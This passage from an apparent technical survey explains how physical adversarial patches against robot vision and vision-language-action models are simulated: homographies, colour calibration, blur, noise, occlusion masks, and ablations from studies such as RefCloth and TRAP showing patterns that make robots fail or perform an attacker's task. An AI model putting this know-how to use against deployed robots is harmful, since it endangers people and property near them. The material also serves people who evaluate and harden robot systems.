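followed by dividing the first two results by the third. The nonzero entry in the middle of the bottom row separates perspective from affine changes, because it makes the divisor vary across the sheet. *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor* (2024), which attacks software that matches points between two views, uses the general form, where all three entries of the bottom row can vary. If $\mathbf{h}_1$, $\mathbf{h}_2$ and $\mathbf{h}_3$ are the rows of the matrix and $\mathbf{p}=(u,v,1)$, the point appears at

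$$x=\frac{\mathbf{h}_1\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\mathbf{h}_3\cdot\mathbf{p}},\qquad y=\frac{\mathbf{h}_2\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\mathbf{h}_3\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

A 60-degree tilt roughly halves one dimension, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The sheet that measured 75 by 75 pixels at 0.8 m is now 38 pixels high, with a near edge of 84 pixels and a far edge of 68. Shrinking the image uniformly to a width of 224 pixels reduces the sheet's height to about 13 pixels.

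The perspective term matters more at close range. For the same sheet and tilt, the near edge appears 1.1 times as long as the far edge at 1.6 m, 1.2 times at 0.8 m and 2.5 times at 0.2 m. An affine approximation may therefore be adequate for a camera across the room, but not for a wrist camera just above the table. Optimising over perspective favours patterns that work even when one half gets far fewer pixels than the other.

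### The homography of a sheet on a table

A homography is the 3 by 3 matrix that maps points on a flat surface to their positions in a camera image. To derive it, let $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$ be the directions of the sheet's two edges in the camera's coordinates, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Let $\mathbf{t}$ be the position of the sheet's centre. The point $(u,v)$ then lies at $u\mathbf{r}_1+v\mathbf{r}_2+\mathbf{t}$. A camera with focal length $f$ and image centre $(c_x,c_y)$ records it at $(x,y)$, where

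$$\lambda\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}f&0&c_x\\0&f&c_y\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{K}\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{r}_1&\mathbf{r}_2&\mathbf{t}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the point's depth, and dividing by it gives the pixel position. The homography is therefore $H=K(\mathbf{r}_1\ \mathbf{r}_2\ \mathbf{t})$. It has no column for height, which a solid object would need, because every point on a flat sheet has height zero.

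Only eight of the nine entries in $H$ are free, because multiplying them all by the same number changes nothing. Four corners of the sheet determine $H$, since each supplies one equation for $x$ and one for $y$. The sheet's pose has only six free numbers, three for position and three for orientation, because $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$ must have equal length and meet at a right angle, which removes the other two. If software moves the four corners of a square at random, the result usually violates this requirement, and a camera could record that view only if the print were not square.

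A sheet lying on a table has even less freedom. It can only slide in two directions and turn, so its tilt relative to a fixed camera is always that of the table. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) instead samples two skews and a rotation angle independently in the image plane. From far away, almost any skewed square matches some pose of some sheet, but often not a pose that is possible on that table. Under an overhead camera, a skew of 0.5 would require the sheet to be tilted 52 degrees from the table.

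Rotation causes a similar problem when the camera views the table at a slant. A camera looking from 60 degrees off vertical would see a square sheet as a shape about 75 pixels wide and 38 high. If someone turned the sheet by 45 degrees on the table, it would appear as a diamond about 106 pixels wide and 53 high. Rotating the sheet's picture by 45 degrees instead gives the same 75 by 38 pixel shape, tilted. The camera would see that only if it rolled, which would also tilt the table and everything on it in the picture.

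Some simulations also leave out the changes in apparent area that real cameras produce. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) samples position, skew and rotation but keeps the patch's area constant. In a real camera image, doubling the distance cuts the area to a quarter, and tilting the patch by 60 degrees cuts it to about half.

Impossible views use up some of a pattern's limited capacity, as any wider distribution does. They may still be useful, since distortions in the image plane can help a pattern transfer to other models. But success under such distortions is weak evidence of how a print will behave on a particular table.

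Liu and colleagues avoid these problems by rotating the simulated sheet about an axis perpendicular to its surface, which keeps its centre, plane and physical size fixed. The projected corners then give one homography for each camera. The method needs accurate camera parameters for every frame. A simulator supplies them, but an outsider would have to estimate them for a real robot.

### Random views or one measured view

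If the camera stays in place, the homography can be calculated rather than guessed, using a photograph of four points at known positions on the table and ignoring lens distortion. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates the mapping from table to image for one installation and combines it with EOT.

The measured matrix describes the whole table plane, so multiplying it by a shift and a rotation in table coordinates gives the correct view of a sheet anywhere on the table, including its size and tilt. For these views, this method is more accurate than random distortion, and no computation is wasted on other views.

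A single homography becomes wrong as soon as the camera moves. With a focal length of 300 pixels, a 5-degree turn shifts the middle of the picture by 26 pixels. After the picture is shrunk to 224 pixels, the shift is 9 pixels, about a third of the width of the patch, which is 26 pixels wide at that size. The turn hardly changes the patch's shape, so adding random shifts would cover most of this error, but a new camera height or a second robot needs a new measurement. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so a single homography is correct for only one moment.

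Sampling can also reflect a camera's known surroundings. Lovisotto and colleagues observed that road signs usually stand on one side of the lane and above the height of a car, so they prioritised perspectives that matched this placement. They also set a minimum sign size, below which the detector would not confidently recognise even an unaltered sign. Someone assessing their own robot can similarly log its camera positions during normal work and sample from those.

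### Where flat models fail

The matrices so far apply only to a pattern that lies in one plane. If the pattern is folded, each side of the crease has its own tilt and needs its own homography. For example, if half of a sheet lies flat under an overhead camera and the other half rises at 60 degrees, a flat model renders the raised half about twice as wide as it appears to the camera. A wrinkled cloth would need a separate homography for every small facet.

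On a curved object, the compression varies continuously. For a label around a can of radius $\rho$, a point at distance $q$ along the surface from the front appears, from far away, at

$$x\approx\frac{f\rho}{d}\sin\left(\frac{q}{\rho}\right)$$

A label 10 cm wide on a can of 4 cm radius looks only 7.6 cm wide, and a centimetre at its edges gets less than a third as many pixels as a centimetre at its centre. When the can turns, parts of the label disappear around the side and others come into view. A homography cannot reproduce either change because it only stretches what is already in the picture.

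Raised parts of a surface, called relief, cause parallax, the apparent shift between points at different depths when the camera moves. When the camera is directly overhead, the top of a 1 cm high ridge on a table 0.8 m away lines up with the table beneath it. At 60 degrees, the top appears about 3 pixels away from the point below it in the 640-pixel frame. Relief can also hide points behind it, and the hidden points change with the camera's position.

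### Textured surfaces and differentiable rendering

Three-dimensional models handle these cases by separating an object's shape from its surface pattern. *Tex3D* (2026) describes each object as a mesh, which consists of corner points in space, triangles between them and a flat texture image. Texture coordinates, usually written $(u,v)$, give each point of the mesh a position in that image, much as each point on the side of a can matches a point on its unwrapped label.

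To draw a pixel, a renderer finds the first triangle of the mesh along the line of sight and works out where the line meets it. It blends the texture coordinates of the triangle's three corners according to the position of that point, reads the colour at that place in the texture and adjusts it for the light. The mesh's shape therefore determines how the texture folds and curves and which parts are hidden. In an attack, the optimiser keeps the mesh fixed and changes only the texture.

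A differentiable renderer also computes how much each texture pixel contributes to each image pixel. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* modified an ordinary renderer to output the texture coordinates for every screen pixel. These coordinates determined the weights of a linear formula for computing the image from the texture, and the weights were recalculated for each new pose.

Robot simulators generally do not supply these derivatives. Lee and colleagues therefore let the simulator draw the scene as $I_{\mathrm{sim}}$ and a differentiable renderer draw the adversarial object as $I_{\mathrm{diff}}$, and combine the two:

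$$I_{\mathrm{adv}}=(1-M)\odot I_{\mathrm{sim}}+M\odot I_{\mathrm{diff}}$$

Here the mask $M$ is 1 where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. *UniTexture* (2026) uses a similar composite with a calibrated renderer to place one texture in the views of a main camera and a wrist camera.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) applied the substitute-gradient method from *Obfuscated Gradients* to flat rectangular patches in a driving simulator. The model received the simulator's picture of the pattern, with full lighting and materials, while a simple perspective transformation served as the differentiable renderer that supplied the gradient. On 20 scenes, patches made this way cut an object detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 43.3% to 0%. An otherwise similar attack without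 the simulator's picture cut it only to 38.7%. The method requires both renderers to draw the pattern in exactly the same place. In the paper's tests with printed photographs, imperfect cropping misaligned the pixels, which Xu and colleagues give as a possible reason why the physical attack was weaker than the digital one.

A realistic shape does not guarantee a realistic picture. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that switching renderers changed a model's internal features by 9 to 26%, even for a plain cloth.

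A three-dimensional pattern's effect also depends on the object that carries it. Lee and colleagues' gripper missed its target in 81.1% of trials with the bottle, but in 65.8% with a dog and 68.3% with a duck. A flat print, by contrast, needs no mesh and works on any flat surface.

### Measurements at steep angles

A robot vision study that did not involve attacks tested how far flat distortions can stand in for real camera movement. In *Learning Dense Visual Descriptors using Image Augmentations for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, Graf, Adrian and colleagues (2022) trained a network to give each pixel a descriptor, a list of numbers that should stay the same for one physical point in every view. A robot can use these descriptors to find the same spot on an object again.

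One version of the network learned from single photographs, which software rotated, rescaled, cropped and distorted in perspective to make artificial second views. Another learned from real pairs of views taken by a moving wrist camera with depth measurement. On test pairs from the moving camera, the first version's typical error was only 1.9 pixels larger than the second's, but 10.1% of its errors exceeded 50 pixels, compared with 5.4% for the second.

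Graf and colleagues then tested one camera movement at a time. The network trained on artificial views performed well when the camera rolled or moved nearer and farther, but its accuracy clearly deteriorated when the camera swung more than 45 degrees around the objects. They attribute this to hidden parts coming into view and visible parts disappearing, which distorting a flat image does not reproduce well.

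Flat perspective distortion still helped. Removing it raised the average error in the main test from 17.2 to 19.6 pixels and the 90th-percentile error from 37 to 56 pixels. Removing rotation and the associated rescaling raised the average error much more, to 97.1 pixels.

These results apply only partly to adversarial prints. The study used solid objects, which have hidden sides that a flat sheet lacks. It also trained a network rather than adjusting a pattern, as an attacker would. The study is better evidence about patterns on cans, boxes and crumpled cloth than about a poster on a wall.

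Lee and colleagues later measured how angle affects an attack. They compared their textured bottle with a flat patch on top of a thin block, optimising both in the same 3D renderer. Each figure below is the share of 500 simulated trials in which the gripper went to the adversarial object. The second column gives the fraction of a flat sheet's height that remains at those angles, calculated from the cosine.

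| Viewing angle | Height remaining | Flat patch | Textured object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 98–100% | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| 10–20° | 94–98% | 61.4% | 74.0% |
| 20–30° | 87–94% | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| 30–40° | 77–87% | 46.4% | 64.0% |
| 40–50° | 64–77% | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| 50–60° | 50–64% | 27.0% | 51.0% |
| 60–70° | 34–50% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| 70–90° | 0–34% | 10.6% | 34.2% |

The flat patch lost more than half of its effect by 40 to 50 degrees, while the bottle lost less than a quarter. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the patch's image becoming smaller and distorted. The bottle's extra height probably helped too, because a large area of the bottle remains visible from the side. Inaccurate perspective cannot explain the difference, since the renderer drew the patch correctly at every angle.

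Steep angles gave the robot less protection against failures of any kind. The gripper missed its proper target in 44.2% of trials with the flat patch, down from 77.0%, and in 56.6% with the bottle, down from 79.0%.

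## Simulating colour, light, blur, noise and occlusion

A geometric transformation moves each point of a pattern to the right pixel but does not change its colour. The printer, the lamp and the camera all change that colour, and an object or the robot's own arm may hide the point. Simulations usually simulate colour changes with photometric jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, colour or noise but not positions. They simulate occlusion with masks.

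### Gain, offset, noise and clipping

The usual photometric model treats the red, green and blue channels separately. If $x_c$ is a pixel's value in channel $c$, on a scale from 0 to 255, the simulated camera records

$$x'_c=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\left(a_c x_c+b_c+n_c\right)$$

The software draws a gain $a_c$ and an offset $b_c$ once for each view, and new noise $n_c$ for every pixel. It clips the resulting values to the range 0 to 255. Equal gains in all three channels brighten or darken the picture, while unequal gains simulate a coloured lamp. A positive offset simulates stray light, which turns black ink dark grey.

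Suppose an orange pixel has red, green and blue values of 210, 120 and 60. A simulated warm lamp applies gains of 1.25, 1.0 and 0.7, and the simulation then adds an offset of 10 and noise of 3, −2 and 1. Green becomes 128 and blue becomes 53, but red would become 275.5, so it is clipped to 255. A neighbouring pixel with a red value of 240 would reach about 310 and is also clipped to 255. The two pixels originally differed by 30 levels of red, and the gain alone would have widened the difference to 37.5, but after clipping their red values are the same. Because the derivative of a clipped value is zero, this view provides no gradient for restoring the lost contrast.

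Under the same lamp, red values of 0 and 255 become 10 and 255, and values of 100 and 130 become 135 and 172.5, so both pairs remain distinct. Optimising over gains and offsets therefore favours patterns that rely on very large contrasts or on differences between mid-range values. It also discourages patterns that depend on an exact colour, since almost every view changes it.

Many cameras compress bright values gradually instead of cutting them off. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Sensor Transfer*, relate the incoming light $S$ to the recorded value $I$ by an S-shaped curve,

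$$I=\frac{255}{1+e^{-AS}}$$

and simulate a longer exposure by adding a constant to $S$. With their value of 0.85 for $A$ and an added constant of 1, red values of 210 and 240 become about 234 and 248. The difference halves but does not vanish.

The part of the picture that the software changes also matters. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) varies the brightness, contrast and noise of the whole picture, as a change of lamp would. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu and colleagues) varies only the patch and uses the same brightness and contrast for both of the robot's cameras. This is a reasonable model of a printing error, which both cameras would record, but it does not cover two cameras that set different exposures.

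Real camera noise depends on brightness. *ISPCloak* (2026) distinguishes shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light, from read noise, which the electronics add at any brightness. A count of $N$ photons varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, so shot noise is about 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Jitter with one fixed noise strength doesn't reproduce this difference between bright and dim scenes. Noise mainly harms fine detail. If two areas differ by 10 levels and the noise is also 10 levels, a single pixel is little help in telling them apart, but averaging over 5 by 5 pixels reduces the noise to 2 levels. Photographs vary for other reasons too, and *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found significant changes in pixel values over short intervals even in a controlled scene.

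### Why the order matters

Carlson and colleagues apply their camera effects in a fixed order: colour errors from the lens, blur, exposure, noise and colour correction. This order roughly follows the path from lens to image file, and changing it alters the resulting image.

The order in which software applies brightness, blur and noise changes the result. Suppose very fine stripes alternate between 0 and 255, and a long exposure doubles every value. If the software doubles first, the bright stripes are clipped at 255, and blurring then gives a mid-grey of about 128. If it blurs first, doubling turns that mid-grey white. The white result is more realistic, because a real lens mixes the light before the sensor saturates. Order also matters for noise. Blurring over 3 by 3 pixels after adding noise cuts the noise to a third, but most sensor noise arises after the lens has blurred the image.

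JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each. A patch 75 pixels wide spans about nine blocks. If it is shrunk to 26 pixels before compression, it spans about three, so compression discards detail nearly three times as coarse relative to the pattern. Shrinking after compression also averages out some of the errors. If a robot's camera sends compressed frames that software then resizes, a simulation that resizes first will overstate the damage from compression.

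Distance also affects blur. Tan and colleagues blur the patch more strongly when the person wearing it appears smaller. Applying a fixed lens blur after shrinking the patch has much the same effect, because a blur 2 pixels wide covers 2.7% of the width of a 75-pixel patch and 5.4% of a 37-pixel one. Blurring the finished picture also mixes the patch's edge with its surroundings, as a lens does. Tan and colleagues blur the patch before rotating it and placing it in the scene, so its edge is less realistic in their simulation.

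### Random jitter or measured colours

Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, compared digital patches with their printed copies and found that the prints were usually darker, by an average of 30 levels out of 255. One patch, meant to hide a person from a detector, worked digitally but failed in print. After they added a slight blur and a fixed darkening of 30 levels to the simulation, a new patch worked in print. Because they added both changes together, this example doesn't show how much each one helped. The 30-level figure is also specific to their printer, camera and lighting.

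The figure does show the weakness of guessing a range of offsets. Random brightness offsets between −20 and 20 would never include a loss of 30. Offsets between −40 and 40 would, but half of them would make the print brighter than the file, and the pattern would have to work in those views too. Colour calibration measures the change instead, by fitting a mapping from intended colours to photographed ones.

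In TRAP, Huang and colleagues print a board of reference colours, photograph it and train a small neural network on the pairs of intended and photographed colours. The network takes the three values of an intended colour and predicts those the camera will record. During optimisation, the pattern's colours pass through this network before the homography places them in the scene. The network is differentiable, so the gradient accounts for the colour change. For example, if two vivid greens look almost identical when photographed, the optimiser gains little by choosing one over the other.

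Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, use a polynomial instead. Their method, TRACO, fits a third-order polynomial to a printed chart photographed by the robot's camera. A full polynomial of this kind has 20 coefficients for each output channel:

$$\hat{x}_c=\sum_{i+j+k\le 3}w_{c,ijk}\,r^i g^j b^k$$

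where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the intended colour values. The terms that mix channels allow the red in the file to affect the green in the photograph, which separate gains cannot do. Ye and colleagues keep the polynomial fixed and add random brightness changes and noise, so calibration supplies the typical colour and jitter covers the variation around it.

A calibration works only as well as it matches the conditions of use, so a new lamp or printer can make it wrong. It also requires a photograph taken under those conditions, preferably with the robot's own camera. An outsider may be unable to get one, whereas jitter requires no such access. An attack that succeeds with calibration is therefore better evidence of the threat from an insider, or to a robot in a public place, than of the threat from a stranger who knows only the model.

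Huang and colleagues support their calibration by showing that the simulated picture looks more like the photograph. Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment that used the real printer and camera instead of a colour model. At each step they printed the current image, photographed it and computed the loss from the photograph, using the identity function for the backward pass. They tested six photographs, one of which was misclassified even before the attack. After the ordinary iterative attack, with changes of at most 4 levels, the classifier still identified three of the photographed prints correctly, but none of the digital files. After the attack that used real photographs, it identified three of the files correctly and none of the prints. These images had adapted to one printer and camera and were less effective as digital files.

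Carlson and colleagues also found a need for specific corrections when they trained networks to make images from a driving game resemble real datasets. The networks mainly lowered the exposure to match Cityscapes, but raised it and added a blue tint to match KITTI, another German dataset. Random jitter wide enough to cover both would also produce many images that resemble neither.

Measuring the camera's own processing takes more than a colour chart. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) describes it as a series of proprietary modules that have no usable derivatives. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* worked around this by training a neural network to imitate the whole processor, and its camera-specific attacks reached targeted success rates above 90%. Other attacks reviewed in *ISPCloak* simulate the processor for the opposite purpose, to help a printed pattern keep working when it is photographed.

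A simulation can also cancel some colour errors without correcting them. In *RefCloth*, Liu and colleagues optimise a tablecloth to change a model's internal features as much as possible compared with a plain cloth. Let $d$ be the change the pattern causes and $b$ the difference between two renderers' versions of the plain cloth. If the patterned cloth came from one renderer and the plain cloth from the other, the squared change would be

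$$\|d+b\|^2=\|d\|^2+2\,d\cdot b+\|b\|^2$$

The middle term rewards any pattern whose effect points in the same direction as the rendering error. Liu and colleagues draw both cloths with the same renderer, so $b$ cancels. Errors that depend on the pattern remain, for example when the renderer reproduces vivid colours wrongly but plain beige correctly.

### Penalties for fine detail and unprintable colours

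Many attacks add penalties to the simulated distortions. Tan and colleagues minimise a weighted sum,

$$L=L_{\mathrm{attack}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{NPS}}+\beta L_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation of the pattern and $L_{\mathrm{NPS}}$ its non-printability score. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring cells:

$$L_{\mathrm{TV}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(p_{i,j}-p_{i+1,j})^2+(p_{i,j}-p_{i,j+1})^2}$$

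In a row of 64 cells, black and white stripes one cell wide have 63 edges, and stripes eight cells wide have only 7, so the smoothness penalty is nine times as large for the fine stripes. Huang and colleagues measured how the weight of this penalty affects fine detail. Increasing the weight 20-fold reduced the share of high-frequency content from 0.283 to 0.016, and another tenfold increase reduced it to 0.004. They state that the patches remained effective, but these figures measure smoothness, not attack success.

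The total variation penalty is cruder than simulated blur because it penalises every edge, including large ones that any camera would record. Blur removes only the detail that would be lost at a given distance. *RefCloth* also limits detail more directly. Its optimiser controls a grid of 33 by 33 points, and software interpolates between them to make a texture of 256 by 256 pixels. The control points are therefore about eight pixels apart, so the texture cannot contain detail much finer than that.

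The non-printability score measures how far each cell is from the nearest colour in a printable set $C$:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPS}}=\sum_{i,j}\min_{c\in C}\left|p_{i,j}-c\right|$$

Tan and colleagues obtained their set by printing a colour palette, photographing it with a phone and reducing the result to 30 colours. *VLAGuard* (2026), which concerns patches against VLA robots, combines EOT with a strict restriction to printable colours instead of a penalty for unprintable ones.

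After printing, the distribution of hues in Tan and colleagues' patches had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.83 with the digital originals, where 1 is a perfect match. They credit the score for this, but they did not test patches made without it. Hue similarity can also miss fading, since a washed-out green can have the same hue as a vivid one. The score keeps the optimiser near colours a printer can make, but it does not predict how those colours will look under a particular lamp. A good calibration does, which makes the score partly redundant.

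### Random masks

Software simulates occlusion by replacing part of the pattern with something else. The simplest method covers a random rectangle in each view, which discourages patterns that rely on one small region. Suppose a pattern has four regions, each hidden independently in a quarter of views. An attack that needs one particular region works in 75% of views, while an attack that needs any two of the four works in 95%. The second design does better because any two visible regions are enough for full success. If the score instead added up the contributions of the visible regions, both designs could have the same average, and random masks would give the optimiser no reason to prefer the second.

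Redundancy uses up space, and patches optimised without masks may have little of it. Huang and colleagues covered parts of finished patches in simulation and counted how often the robot still completed the attacker's task:

| Part hidden | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at the edge | 44.4% | 62.9% | 8.6% |
| 25% at the edge | 0% | 17.1% | 0% |
| 50% at the edge | 0% | 0% | 0% |
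| 10% in the centre | 2.8% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 25% in the centre | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| 50% in the centre | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without occlusion, the average rates over all tasks were 48.1%, 33.7% and 75.8%. These are not an exact baseline, as InstructVLA's 62.9% with part of the patch hidden shows, and the percentages seem to come from only about 35 trials each. Even so, hiding a tenth of the patch at its centre nearly eliminated the attack's effect on two of the three models. Huang and colleagues suggest adding occlusion to the optimisation as a remedy but did not test it.

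Independent random masks also don't reproduce the way occlusion persists from one image to the next. Suppose the arm hides a patch 20% of the time. If each image is independent, the patch has an 11% chance of being visible in all of ten consecutive images and about a one in ten million chance of being hidden in all ten. If the arm instead stays still throughout, the chances are 80% and 20%. Independent masks therefore make an attack that needs the patch visible in all ten images look much weaker than it would be, and an attack that needs only one look stronger. The difference doesn't affect an optimiser that handles each image separately, because the patch is hidden equally often in both cases.

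### Masks from the robot and the scene

A more realistic mask has the shape of the robot. *Cloak* (2026) builds such masks to train robots, so that a policy trained with one gripper can work with another. It uses the robot's joint positions to calculate where each link (a rigid part between joints) is, then projects the links' three-dimensional shapes into the wrist camera's picture. During training, it varies the outline by adding rounded bars along the edge and cutting discs out of the interior. It then fills the mask with a shifted copy of the same picture, because a solid colour would look unlike anything in the pictures the policy receives in use. Someone assessing a robot could use the same calculation with recorded joint positions to test a patch as the arm passes over it. The masks would then move smoothly from frame to frame and cover the patch at the right stage of the task.

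If the simulator supplies depth, it can work out occlusion by every object in the scene. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu and colleagues compare the distance to the patch, $z_p$, with the distance to the nearest thing in the original scene, $z_s$, at each pixel $x$ of each camera's picture:

$$M(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_p(x)\le z_s(x)+\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The patch appears where $M$ is 1, and the original scene stays where $M$ is 0. The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because a patch on a table has almost the same depth as the table, so small numerical errors would otherwise hide parts of it. If the tolerance is too large, the patch shows through thin objects lying on it. Only visible cells receive a gradient from a given view, so cells that an object usually covers have little influence on the optimisation.

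*RefCloth* also calculates a separate mask for each camera. The wrist camera needs particular care because the cloth lowered task success more than twice as much when it appeared only in the wrist view as when only in the main view.

Both studies optimise on images recorded in advance, when the robot was moving normally. A successful attack changes the arm's path, so the arm hides different parts of the pattern. Ye and colleagues suggest a solution with their method, which runs the robot again after each round of optimisation and uses the situations it reaches as data for the next round. They did this to update the target movements, but new runs with depth-based masks would also update the occlusion.

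### What simple jitter omits

A single gain and offset for a whole patch cannot reproduce a shadow that crosses it. If a shadow halves the pixel values in the left part of a uniform area with a value of 200, it creates an edge between 100 and 200 that is not in the printed pattern. A highlight on glossy paper is also local, and it moves across the sheet as a wrist camera moves. Simulating either effect requires gains and offsets that vary from point to point, or a renderer that models the lamps, the paper and the objects that cast shadows.

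Automatic exposure sets the gain according to what is in the picture. Suppose a camera keeps the average value at 110 and values are proportional to light. Before adjustment, a pale sheet would record as 230 and everything else as 110. When the sheet fills 10% of the picture, the camera multiplies all values by 0.90, which brings the sheet to 207. When the gripper descends and the sheet fills 40%, the factor is 0.70 and the sheet records as 160. Random jitter may include both gains, but it pairs them with distances at random and leaves out the pattern's own effect on exposure. Automatic white balance can behave similarly, since a large red cloth may make the camera reduce red across the whole picture, including on the objects the robot has to recognise.

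Motion blur acts in one direction, while ordinary simulated blur acts equally in all directions. If a wrist camera with a 300-pixel focal length moves sideways at 0.3 metres per second, 0.4 metres above a sheet, the image shifts 4.5 pixels during a 1/50-second exposure. Stripes with a 4-pixel period keep about 11% of their contrast if they run perpendicular to the motion, and all of it if they run parallel. Stripes with a 16-pixel period keep at least 87% at any angle.

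Many sensors read an image row by row, and this rolling shutter adds a skew. If the same camera reads 480 rows in 16 milliseconds, a sheet 150 rows high takes 5 milliseconds, and its bottom edge shifts by about 1 pixel relative to its top. At that speed the skew is a smaller problem than the motion blur. Flickering light can matter more. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020) models each row's brightness under a flickering lamp as the lamp's average output during that row's exposure. The gain therefore varies between rows, and the picture shows horizontal bands that a person in the room cannot see. Sayles and colleagues controlled the flicker of coloured LEDs to make a classifier give an answer of their choice in up to 84% of cases. The attack worked best with exposures shorter than 1/750 of a second, because longer ones average out the flicker within each row.

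## Controlled experiments in simulation: what the augmentations contribute

A simulator can repeat a robot task from the same starting position and change only the pattern in view. Real trials rarely allow this, because the light, the objects and the robot's movements differ slightly each time. In *RefCloth*, Liu and colleagues used simulation in this way to measure what each part of an attack with a simulated tablecloth contributed.

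They optimised the pattern on OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the openly released VLA model OpenVLA. They then tested the pattern, unchanged, on π0 and π0.5, two VLA models from the company Physical Intelligence. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four ten-task suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The optimiser used images from only four of the Spatial tasks. Each model attempted each suite 100 times under every condition.

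### Separating the cloth from its pattern

Adding any cloth changes the scene, so a drop in success may not be due to the optimisation. Liu and colleagues therefore compared four conditions: no cloth, a plain beige cloth, cloths with random patterns, and the optimised cloth. The three random patterns had the same typical and maximum colour change as the optimised one and were within 3.8% of its total variation.

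On average across the four suites, π0 completed 89.75% of tasks with no cloth, 75.75% with the plain cloth, 56.0% with the random cloths and 13.25% with the optimised cloth. π0.5 completed 94.0%, 92.75%, 86.4% and 49.0% under the same conditions. Compared with the plain cloth, random patterns lowered the completion rate by 19.75 points for π0 and 6.33 for π0.5, while the optimised pattern lowered it by 62.5 and 43.75.

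The plain cloth alone lowered π0's success on the Long suite from 79% to 43%, and the optimised pattern lowered it further, to 2%. Without the plain cloth as a control, the whole 77-point fall would be attributed to the pattern, although 36 of those points came from the cloth. In the other seven combinations of model and suite, the plain cloth changed success by at most 8 points.

The drop in success also depends on how fragile the target model is. On the Spatial suite, the optimised cloth lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, the model used to make it, from 99% to 59%, and that of π0 from 89% to 12%. Random cloths lowered π0's success rate by 25 percentage points on this suite, so π0 seems to be sensitive to unfamiliar patterns in general.

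### Rotating, mirroring and shifting the pattern

During optimisation, the software randomly rotated the pattern on the cloth by any angle, mirrored it half the time and shifted it slightly. It made these changes in the cloth's texture coordinates, so the pattern moved while the cloth stayed where it was. At each step, it used the same change for both cameras. The renderer then drew the cloth from each camera's recorded position, so the size, perspective and occlusion were correct.

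Liu and colleagues also optimised a cloth without these surface changes. The table gives the drop in success compared with the plain cloth, in percentage points. The random column shows the average of the three random cloths.

| Model and suite | Success with plain cloth | Drop, random | Drop, optimised without surface changes | Drop, optimised with surface changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, Spatial | 89% | 25 | 44 | 77 |
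| π0, Object | 88% | 22 | 27 | 58 |
| π0, Goal | 83% | 13 | 43 | 74 |
| π0, Long | 43% | 19 | 30 | 41 |
| π0.5, Spatial | 98% | −1 | 2 | 38 |
| π0.5, Object | 100% | 9 | 12 | 62 |
| π0.5, Goal | 95% | 8 | 11 | 28 |
| π0.5, Long | 78% | 9 | 24 | 47 |

The surface changes raised the mean drop in success by 26.5 points on π0 and by 31.5 on π0.5. The gain on π0's Long suite looks small only because success was already low without them. On π0.5, the cloth optimised without the surface changes did little better than random cloths, with a mean drop of 12.25 points compared with 6.33. This comparison is approximate because the random cloths matched the statistics of the cloth optimised with the surface changes, which had a smoother pattern.

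Adding source tasks did not make up for leaving out surface changes. Without surface changes, going from one source task to four raised the mean drop by 9.25 points on π0 and lowered it by 0.5 points on π0.5. With surface changes, a single source task produced mean drops of 66.25 points on π0 and 44.25 points on π0.5, slightly more than four tasks did.

Liu and colleagues explain these results by noting that the arm reaches along different paths in different tasks, so it covers different parts of the cloth. In their account, moving the pattern around during optimisation prevents it from relying on the parts that happened to be visible in the source images. Results on the six Spatial tasks that the optimiser had not used fit this explanation. In 60 attempts at those tasks, the surface changes reduced successes by 15 on π0 and by 19 on π0.5. None of these results show that the pattern had become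 robust to a rotated cloth, because the cloth never turned during the tests and no printed cloth can turn into its own mirror image.

The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about transfer to new tasks and models, not about printing and photography. The experiment also switched rotation, mirroring and shifts on or off together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

Nor did the objective require the pattern to have the same effect in every orientation. Let $d_u$ be the change in the model's internal features when the pattern has the random rotation, reflection and shift $u$. The optimiser maximised the average squared size of this change, which has two parts:

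$$\mathbb{E}_u\|d_u\|^2=\|\mathbb{E}_u d_u\|^2+\mathbb{E}_u\|d_u-\mathbb{E}_u d_u\|^2$$

The first part is the change common to all orientations, and the second is the change that varies between them. Both count equally, so a pattern can score well by disturbing the model differently at each orientation. That is enough to make a robot fail, but an attacker who wants one particular movement needs the targeted form of EOT.

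### When two renderers disagree

The optimiser needs a differentiable renderer, but the robots in the tests received images from LIBERO's simulator. Even for the plain cloth, OpenVLA-OFT's internal features differed between the two sets of images by 16% on average over 32 scenes. Drawing the plain and patterned cloths with the same renderer cancels this constant error, but not errors that depend on the pattern. To measure the benefit of using the same renderer, Liu and colleagues also optimised cloths with the simulator's plain cloth as the reference.

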